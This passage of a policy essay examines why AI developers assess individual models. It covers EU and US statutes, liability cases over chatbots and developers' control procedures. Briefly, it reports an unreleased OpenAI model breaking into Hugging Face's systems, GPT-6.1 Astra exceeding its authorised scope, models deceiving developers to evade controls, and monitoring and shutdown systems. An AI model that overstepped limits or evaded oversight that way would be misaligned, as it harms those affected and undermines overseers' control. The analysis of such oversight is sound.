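Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act's distinction between models and systems leaves a gap in regulation. The provider of a model with systemic risk has many duties, but a company that builds a product on that model mostly has only transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, unless the product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. In his account, a model's potential for systemic risk becomes actual harm through the system built on it, yet the law may class that system as minimal risk. He worries that companies could exploit this by putting powerful models into products that look harmless.

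Carey cites the third draft of the Code. The final version closes part of the gap by telling providers to take account of the systems around their models. But a provider can assess only products it knows about or can foresee, so the gap remains for products that other companies build later without telling it.

Carey also overstates his case when he says that any system containing a model with systemic risk necessarily carries that risk. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a counterexample, at least for cybersecurity, because its classifiers kept it from matching Mythos 5. Builders can add or remove danger, so the case for assessing systems is stronger than it would be if systems simply inherited their models' risks.

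Carey acknowledges that closing the gap would have drawbacks. Extra duties on everyone who builds on or fine-tunes a model would heavily burden small companies. They would also split the work of managing one risk among many firms, and perhaps none of them would see the whole risk.

The gap is wider now than when Carey described it in August 2025. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply that month. The rules for high-risk systems were due a year later, but the EU has postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. In December 2026, for example, the provider of a frontier model has duties concerning systemic risk, but the Act's high-risk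 duties for a hiring tool built on that model are still a year away. The tool must meanwhile comply with other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

For now, the EU regulates models more fully than systems. This is the result of an unplanned delay, so it is weak evidence of which unit lawmakers thought more dangerous.

### California and New York

Three American bills used the same figure, 10^26 operations, but added different conditions to it. The table lists separately what triggers each one, which company has the duties, and what that company has to assess.

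| Law | What triggers the duties | Who has the duties | What the company must assess | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption), high-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | The model's provider | The model, and systemic risks from its development, release or use | Model rules apply; high-risk system rules postponed |
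| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or large-scale fine-tuning of such a model | The developer who trained or fine-tuned the model | Whether the model or a version of it could cause critical harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The frontier developer | Catastrophic risk from its frontier models, including internal use | In force since January 2026 |
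| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | The large frontier developer | Catastrophic risk, in terms close to SB 53 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047 was the most demanding. It would have required developers to take precautions before training began, including having a way to shut the model down completely. Before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or making it available to others, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill also covered copies of the model and copies combined with other software. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, if another developer fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, the result would have counted as a new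 covered model, and that developer would have been responsible for it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people used a system in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but requires much less of developers, mainly publishing and reporting. A rough threshold may be easier to accept when crossing it has milder consequences.

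SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The revenue test is a small step towards entity-based regulation, in which features of a company trigger the rules. But a wealthy company that has never begun to train a frontier model has no duties under SB 53, however many agents it runs on other companies' models.

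SB 53 also covers internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also review its safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risk. Unreleased models like those that METR found in use at Anthropic would come under SB 53 if their training took more than 10^26 operations. The public would learn less about them than about a released model, because release reports are public and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

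SB 53 has no single definition of a "catastrophic incident", but two related terms do the work. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
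- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control or theft of weights that leads to death or injury. They also include cases where a frontier model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

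SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a frontier model", but the singular generally includes the plural in California's codes, so an attack by several frontier models acting together could count. The definition excludes harm that builds up through many small incidents and harm in which no frontier model plays a material part. If the hundred copies of the 20-billion-parameter model caused $2 billion of damage in one afternoon, the event would fall outside the definition because the model was trained with too little compute to count as a frontier model.

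New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test based on how much a developer had spent on compute. Amendments in 2026 replaced that test with the revenue figure from California's SB 53 and brought most of the other wording into line with that law. The reporting deadlines still differ, and developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. The two states now require frontier developers to do much the same assessment of much the same models. New York largely copied California, so the similarity doesn't show that the two states independently agreed on the right unit to assess.

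### The dispute over thresholds

Critics point out that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI reported that it solved 70% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with about 45% for o1-preview, a larger reasoning model released at the same time. The comparison shows that a smaller model with the right training can beat a larger one on an important task, but it does not show that o1-mini was below any legal threshold, because OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model.

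A second difficulty is that the EU counts the computation used to train a model to reason towards its total, but not the computation the model uses to reason about each question. A higher token limit might have helped Claude Mythos Preview get further in AISI's simulated network attack, but it would not have changed the model's legal position.

Improvements after training, such as better tools, prompting and fine-tuning, have a similar effect. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. For the 20-billion-parameter model, a factor of 5 would give the equivalent of 6 × 10^24 operations, still below the EU's threshold, while a factor of 30 would give 3.6 × 10^25, about the same as the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The gains vary a great deal between tasks, so this calculation does not show that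 the small model would match the large one in general.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. Carey cites an estimate of around 25 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that, by some estimates, hundreds of models will cross the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than compute, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

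Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. On this view, a crude measure is acceptable because it only determines which developers must run tests, and the tests then show how dangerous the model is. As an alternative trigger, capability tests provide better evidence but come later and cost more. Some researchers instead propose "effective compute", which adjusts for improvements in training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have not agreed on how to calculate it.

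This defence works better against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models than against the complaint that they miss some. A harmless model above the threshold gets some unnecessary testing, and in the EU its developer can ask for an exemption, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never get the later tests. Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems, because raising it spares more harmless models but also misses more efficient, dangerous ones. No plausible threshold would account for the hundred agents either, because the calculation doesn't include the number of copies.

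Lawmakers can add a lower threshold for a particular danger. Biden's order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A developer could avoid this threshold by mixing in enough other data that biological sequences were no longer the main part, even if the model had learned from every known protein sequence.

The other remedy is to update the general threshold. The Commission can change it on its own authority but had left the figure unchanged in the July 2026 text. Only the legislature can change California's threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

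## How liability law looks for a product and a responsible maker

The statutes on frontier AI mostly tell developers what to do before any harm occurs. Liability law applies afterwards, when someone who has been harmed (the claimant) asks a court to make another party pay. The claimant normally has to name a defendant, show that the defendant acted carelessly or supplied something defective, and show that this caused the harm.

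According to the accountability explanation, developers assess one model at a time because liability law looks for a product and a responsible maker. A company can expect a court to ask how safe its own model was, so it tests that model and records the results. It has less reason to study a harm that no claimant could trace to a single company.

### Negligence and product liability

Negligence is about the defendant's conduct. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. If a company released a tutoring chatbot without checking how it responded to suicidal children, a court could find the release careless. The claimant could still lose if a proper check would have found nothing wrong, because the harm would then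 have happened even if the company had been careful.

Product liability concerns the thing a company supplied. Lawyers often call it strict liability because the claimant may not have to prove carelessness, only a defect. A product can be defective because one item departs from its design, like a cracked bottle, because the design itself is unsafe, or because the maker failed to warn people about a danger. The first kind of defect matters little for AI models because every copy of the weights is the same, so most claims concern design and warnings. American courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

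A company that makes a part for another company's product can be liable if the part was defective, but usually not just because the other company built a bad product around a sound part. An AI model is such a part when another company builds a product on it. The model's developer therefore benefits from a clear record of what the model does and how customers should use it, which is roughly what a system card provides.

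### Two agents and one large loss

Suppose a small manufacturer uses a buying agent from one developer, and its parts supplier uses a selling agent from another. The buying agent increases its next order by 20% whenever the price rises, because a rising price often means a shortage. It keeps ordering until the price stops rising. The selling agent raises its price by 10% after every order of 1,000 parts or more, because large orders often mean strong demand. Each developer tested its agent with human traders, found that it worked well, and described its behaviour accurately to customers.

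One night the agents deal with each other. The buying agent orders 1,000 parts at $10 each, the price rises, the next order is larger, and the price rises again. Each order costs 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times as much as the one before. By the time an employee stops the agents, they have agreed 20 orders, with a total price of:

$10,000 × (1.32^20 − 1) / 0.32 ≈ $8 million

The manufacturer needed about 5,000 parts and has bought about 187,000. It had set a $2 million limit on any single order but none on the total. Even the last order, at about $1.95 million, was within the limit.

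The supplier's simplest claim is in contract, for the price. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The manufacturer could argue that the orders were a mistake, but a 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, suggests how difficult that might be. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. They found that he did not know the other side would be mistaken, and held that the exchange breached its contract by cancelling. The developers in the parts example also did not foresee the spiral.

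The manufacturer also has a contract with the developer of its buying agent. If the developer promised only that the agent would work as described, it kept that promise, and the contract probably limits what the developer would have to pay even for a breach. The manufacturer has no contract with the selling agent's developer.

The manufacturer could sue either developer for negligence. If the records survive, the manufacturer could show that each agent contributed, because the loss would not have happened without both. Proving carelessness is harder. Its best argument is that a reasonable developer would have limited total spending, which would have cost almost nothing, but that works only against the buying agent's developer. The selling agent's developer can reply that it had no duty to protect the other side from a bad bargain.

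If the manufacturer instead complains that nobody tested the agents together, it has to show that such a test would have exposed the spiral. To do that, it would need the exact version of each agent from two companies, one of which it has never dealt with. These agents follow simple rules, but real agents built on language models behave less consistently, so repeating the test might not produce the same result. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, reasoning that businesses should divide such risks by contract.

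In a recent California case, described in Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate*, patients sued the drug company Gilead for delaying a safer HIV drug, but did not claim that the drug they took was defective. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim and expressed "significant doubts" that state law allows negligence claims over a product without a defect. It did not base its decision on those doubts, and one justice thought that such claims could sometimes succeed. A manufacturer that sued in that court while accepting that both agents were sound would be taking a considerable risk.

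A stronger claim would be that the missing limit is a design defect. An agent that behaves exactly as it did in its developer's tests can still be badly designed, since the tests may show only that it does what the developer intended. But the loss is still purely financial, and a federal judge ruled in December 2025 that product liability under New York law requires physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the ruling, which came in a gambling-addiction case against DraftKings.

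The manufacturer will therefore probably have to pay most of the $8 million, unless the supplier agrees to take some parts back. A court might well think this fair, because the manufacturer could also have set a limit on the total. But neither developer would have much legal reason to test its agent with the other's.

The result could differ if the agents had met on a marketplace with its own rules. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term "federated governance" for this arrangement, in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. The marketplace operator could have capped total orders, and the manufacturer could have sued it for failing to enforce its own rules. The open internet may have no such operator. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's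 controls can address.

### The problem of many hands

The example has only two developers and two users. Real systems often involve many more people, and each may have played too small a part in a harm to deserve the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in writing about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing safety locks and a poor response to early reports all contributed to the overdoses.

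*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Nissenbaum and two co-authors, returns to the problem and argues that machine learning makes it worse, because different organisations may collect the data, train the model, write the software tools and run the finished product. Naming one provider for each model gives a regulator or claimant somewhere to start, but that provider may not have made the mistake that caused the harm.

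Nissenbaum's 1996 article also describes people's habit of blaming the computer. California addressed this with AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither developer in the parts example could make that argument. But AB 316 leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Each developer could still blame the other's agent, or the manufacturer's failure to set a limit.

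Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who start from an AI's behaviour may also lose sight of managers' decisions.

### What claimants have attacked in court

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app caused the death.

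The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Judge Conway treated the app as a product, but only where the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. She drew on a case where a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the app, hit someone.

Garcia complained that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Only the mannerisms plausibly come from the model, and even those may partly depend on the instructions given to each character. A developer could fix the other three problems without changing the model's weights, and testing the weights would not reveal them.

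The claim against Google concerned the model. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI, then supplied technology and computing power that the app needed. Judge Conway held that this was enough to allege that Google had made a defective component. The alleged defect was how human the model seemed. Only publishing technology similar to what Character.AI used would not have been enough.

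On negligence, the judge found that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk, and that they could control that risk. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

Garcia's case did not go to trial. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle several such suits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

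Lawyers disagree about what the ruling settled. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from an organisation that represented Garcia, describes the central issue as whether the language model was a defective product, although the judge's conclusion concerned the app. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the ruling as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while the defence-side article on Mondaq treats that question as open. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, says that early wins like this may give claimants "false hope".

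The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in August 2025. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that they accused OpenAI of distributing a defective product, putting profits ahead of children's safety and failing to warn parents. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

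In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI. According to National Law Review, the claimants say that ChatGPT agrees too readily with users, that it lacks safety features, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. The first complaint concerns the model, the second the app, and the third the company's conduct, and a claimant can make all three in one lawsuit. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court agreed, the product liability claims could fail, though negligence claims might survive.

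One federal judge has framed the issue around a particular model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in April 2026 that a similar case in state court did not justify dismissing a suit by Soelberg's estate. He wrote that whether "GPT-o4", apparently a slip for GPT-4o, encouraged delusions that led to the mother's death was a somewhat different question from whether it encouraged delusions that led to the son's suicide. The ruling was procedural, but it shows how one model can raise different questions about each victim.

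Newer suits still combine several kinds of claim. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three suits that Tech Justice Law filed in October 2026, one of them over the suicide of Mathias Habib, aged 15. The claims include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death. Habib's family says that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient and that OpenAI designed the platform to keep users engaged.

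OpenAI is also defending suits in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is not a product at all. After the claimants amended their suits, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, as *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November.

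Cases about social media have gone further. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a California trial in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the child regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. If the verdict stands, people suing AI companies will have more reason to challenge features such as memory, age checks and anything that prolongs a conversation. To prepare for such claims, a developer would have to test its whole product, including how people use it over several months.

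### The new EU rules on defective products

In the EU, companies will find it much harder to argue that a chatbot is a service. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its preamble lists AI systems as examples of software and says courts should treat their providers as manufacturers. The Directive does not mention models separately, but a model inside a larger system would fit its definition of a component.

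The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. But a company can turn an old product into a new one by modifying it substantially, including through a software update. A court may therefore have to decide whether putting a new model into an existing chatbot created a new product. It could find that it did if the new model increased the danger and changed what the chatbot did in a way the company had not foreseen.

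A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 lists circumstances that courts must consider. One is "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that customers are likely to use with it, including products connected to it. A maker therefore cannot assume that a court will judge its product as if it worked alone.

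The wording covers other products' effects on the maker's product but does not directly mention that product's effects on them. When two products influence each other, however, each maker has to consider how the other's product will affect its own.

Suppose two agents from different companies control a family's heating and home battery. Each works safely alone, but together they overload the wiring and the house burns down. The preamble gives a smart home as its example of connected products, so this case is close to what the lawmakers had in mind. A court could ask whether each maker should have foreseen how the other's agent would behave. Article 7 does not require either company to test the agents together, but a company that had never done so would have a weaker defence if the two products were often sold together.

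If both products are defective, the family can claim the full amount from either maker, and the makers can then divide the cost between them. If only one is defective, its maker owes the full amount even if someone else contributed to the harm. If neither is defective, the family gets nothing under the Directive. Shared liability makes it easier for claimants to collect the money, but they must still prove that at least one product was defective.

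The Directive makes that proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume them once the claimant shows they are likely. The preamble says a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

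None of this would help the manufacturer with the $8 million bill. Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, which covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss. It is also doubtful that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent count as products used together, since they have different owners with opposing interests.

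The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. In certain cases, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that suffers a loss like the manufacturer's must therefore rely on contract and on each country's rules about fault.

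### Whether liability has changed what developers test

The evidence that fear of lawsuits led developers to assess models is weak. The clearest reported effects of lawsuits are on products. Thubron says OpenAI made several changes because of the Raine case, including stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. That is evidence that a lawsuit can change a chatbot's behaviour, but not that the Raine case changed how OpenAI tests its models.

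In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. The timing fits the accountability explanation. But OpenAI presented the change as part of its work with mental health experts, and it would have had good reason to make it after learning of such harm even if nobody could sue. OpenAI was also already testing each new model, and the change only widened what it tested for.

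Chatbot lawsuits are unlikely to have started the practice of assessing safety one model at a time, because model cards and OpenAI's long card for GPT-4 both appeared well before Garcia sued in October 2024. Companies can prepare for lawsuits before anyone files one, but showing that they did would require internal documents or accounts from the people who designed the tests.

The tests also focus on different harms from the lawsuits. System cards give much space to biological weapons and cyberattacks, while these lawsuits concern suicide, delusions and a shooting. The duties in the EU and California statutes are much closer to what the cards cover. Today's assessments may therefore owe more to accountability to regulators than to fear of damages, though companies were running many of these tests before the statutes applied.

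Liability can also discourage testing. Garcia's lawyers relied on research in which Google employees had warned about the dangers of the company's language models. Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support a finding that Google knew Character.AI was defective. A company worried only about American lawsuits might decide to put fewer such warnings in writing.

The EU Directive reduces the benefit to a company of not knowing about a defect in its product. The company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, but the court must judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company knew. Careful testing can help a company find and fix a discoverable defect before a customer encounters it. However, the duty to hand over evidence may make some lawyers nervous about running tests whose results the company might have to disclose.

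*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. In return, those developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. The plan depends on developers fearing such claims enough to accept outside scrutiny. If a government tried it, developers' response would be better evidence of how much they fear liability than anything now available.

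The new EU rules offer another way to check whether liability determines what companies assess. If it does, we should expect companies that sell connected consumer products in Europe to begin testing them with other companies' products. We should also expect this testing to be more common for consumer products than for similar products sold only to businesses, because businesses can rarely claim under the Directive.

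Liability law often depends on control. Judge Conway's finding of a duty required that the defendants could control the risk. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce after the sale. A developer may test only its own model because it is thinking about who could sue it, or because that model is the one thing it can change.

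## What a company can test and stop

According to the control explanation, developers test their own models because those are the ones they can do something about. A developer holds its models' weights, keeps the logs of what they do on its servers, and can shut them down. It tests a model before release to make decisions such as whether to launch it, add a safeguard or train it further. If a test shows that a competitor's model is dangerous, the company can only warn the competitor or the government. A company with limited staff and computing power would therefore use most of both to test models it can change or withhold.

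### How OpenAI gets from a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety framework, tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

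On paper, OpenAI assesses deployments, a wider category than new models. The procedure starts when OpenAI plans a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and create risks that no earlier safeguards report covers. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI releases the weights.

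Staff first run automated tests and compare the results with scores that OpenAI chose in advance. To approximate what a capable attacker could achieve, they use a version of the model that rarely refuses, its most powerful settings and the best scaffolds available. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stricter conditions.

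The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The power to stop a model therefore rests mainly with the people who run the business.

Under this procedure, OpenAI makes decisions only about its own models, though competitors' releases can affect those decisions. When judging how much risk remains, the advisory group considers whether other developers have already released models past the same threshold, and with what safeguards. If a competitor releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more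 protective than the competitor.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document for its legal duties in California and the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, in the EU. It also treats manipulation differently from weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI considers many manipulation risks, such as campaigns to influence elections, easier to address by monitoring use after release than by testing the model beforehand. OpenAI can monitor use because the model runs on its servers.

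### What happened with Astra

OpenAI used this procedure on GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to this view the night before, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

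The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest frontier training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that checks activity inside the model as it processes each token. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors.

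The monitoring came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI could have stopped the model but was not watching it closely enough to do so in time.

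OpenAI can also keep a finished model from the public. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An outside tester with the same results could have advised OpenAI to wait or published a warning, but could not have stopped the release.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the best guide to its procedure. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during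 internal deployment, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when it releases them.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Other developers' policies have a similar purpose. Their details differ, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they share, including set times for testing, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight.

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. The company runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body reviews the safety case before an external launch.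 For some levels concerning AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in force in 2025, gave the final decision on thresholds and deployment to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together. They had to report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors.

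All three companies leave the final decision about their own models to their own leaders or committees. The control explanation predicts this, but any other arrangement would be surprising, since a company's internal policy cannot give it authority over another company.

### Stopping a model that is already running

To stop a model, a company needs the right computer systems as well as the authority. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene.

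*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how OpenAI can stop a research job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still authorised. To stop the job, OpenAI cancels the authorisation. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

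In this system, OpenAI approves and stops work by the job. If a job runs a hundred agents under one number, OpenAI can stop them all with one instruction, whichever models they use. Its practical control over its own research is therefore not limited to one model at a time. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down released models.

### What a developer cannot reach

A developer can usually buy access to a competitor's released model. It does not get the weights, the training data or a "helpful-only" version, so refusals may hide what the model can do. It also has no ordinary way to test a competitor's models before release, when the results could still affect the launch.

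The competitor's terms of service are another obstacle. AI companies commonly prohibit customers from using a model's output to develop a competing model, and a tester who asks many questions about weapons may look like a malicious user. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Its terms therefore did not rule out safety tests, but OpenAI needed Anthropic's continued permission to run them.

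Customers' scaffolds are even harder to examine because there are many and most are private. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. Anthropic could not have obtained the scaffold to test before releasing the model. But because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could detect the attacks and ban the accounts.

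Honest customers also have reasons to keep their systems secret. A bank may not want the supplier of its model to see how its trading agent works, especially if the supplier also serves other banks. Some governments combine models with classified data, and Goemans and colleagues say the developer may then find it very hard to estimate what the combination can do. They suggest that a company whose system makes a model much more capable should share responsibility for testing it. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests covered. They acknowledge that these companies would be hard to find, because most products built on frontier models add little capability.

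Competition law makes developers cautious about working together, but it treats joint testing differently from joint decisions. American and EU law both prohibit agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a safety purpose does not automatically excuse them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers was justified because price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work.

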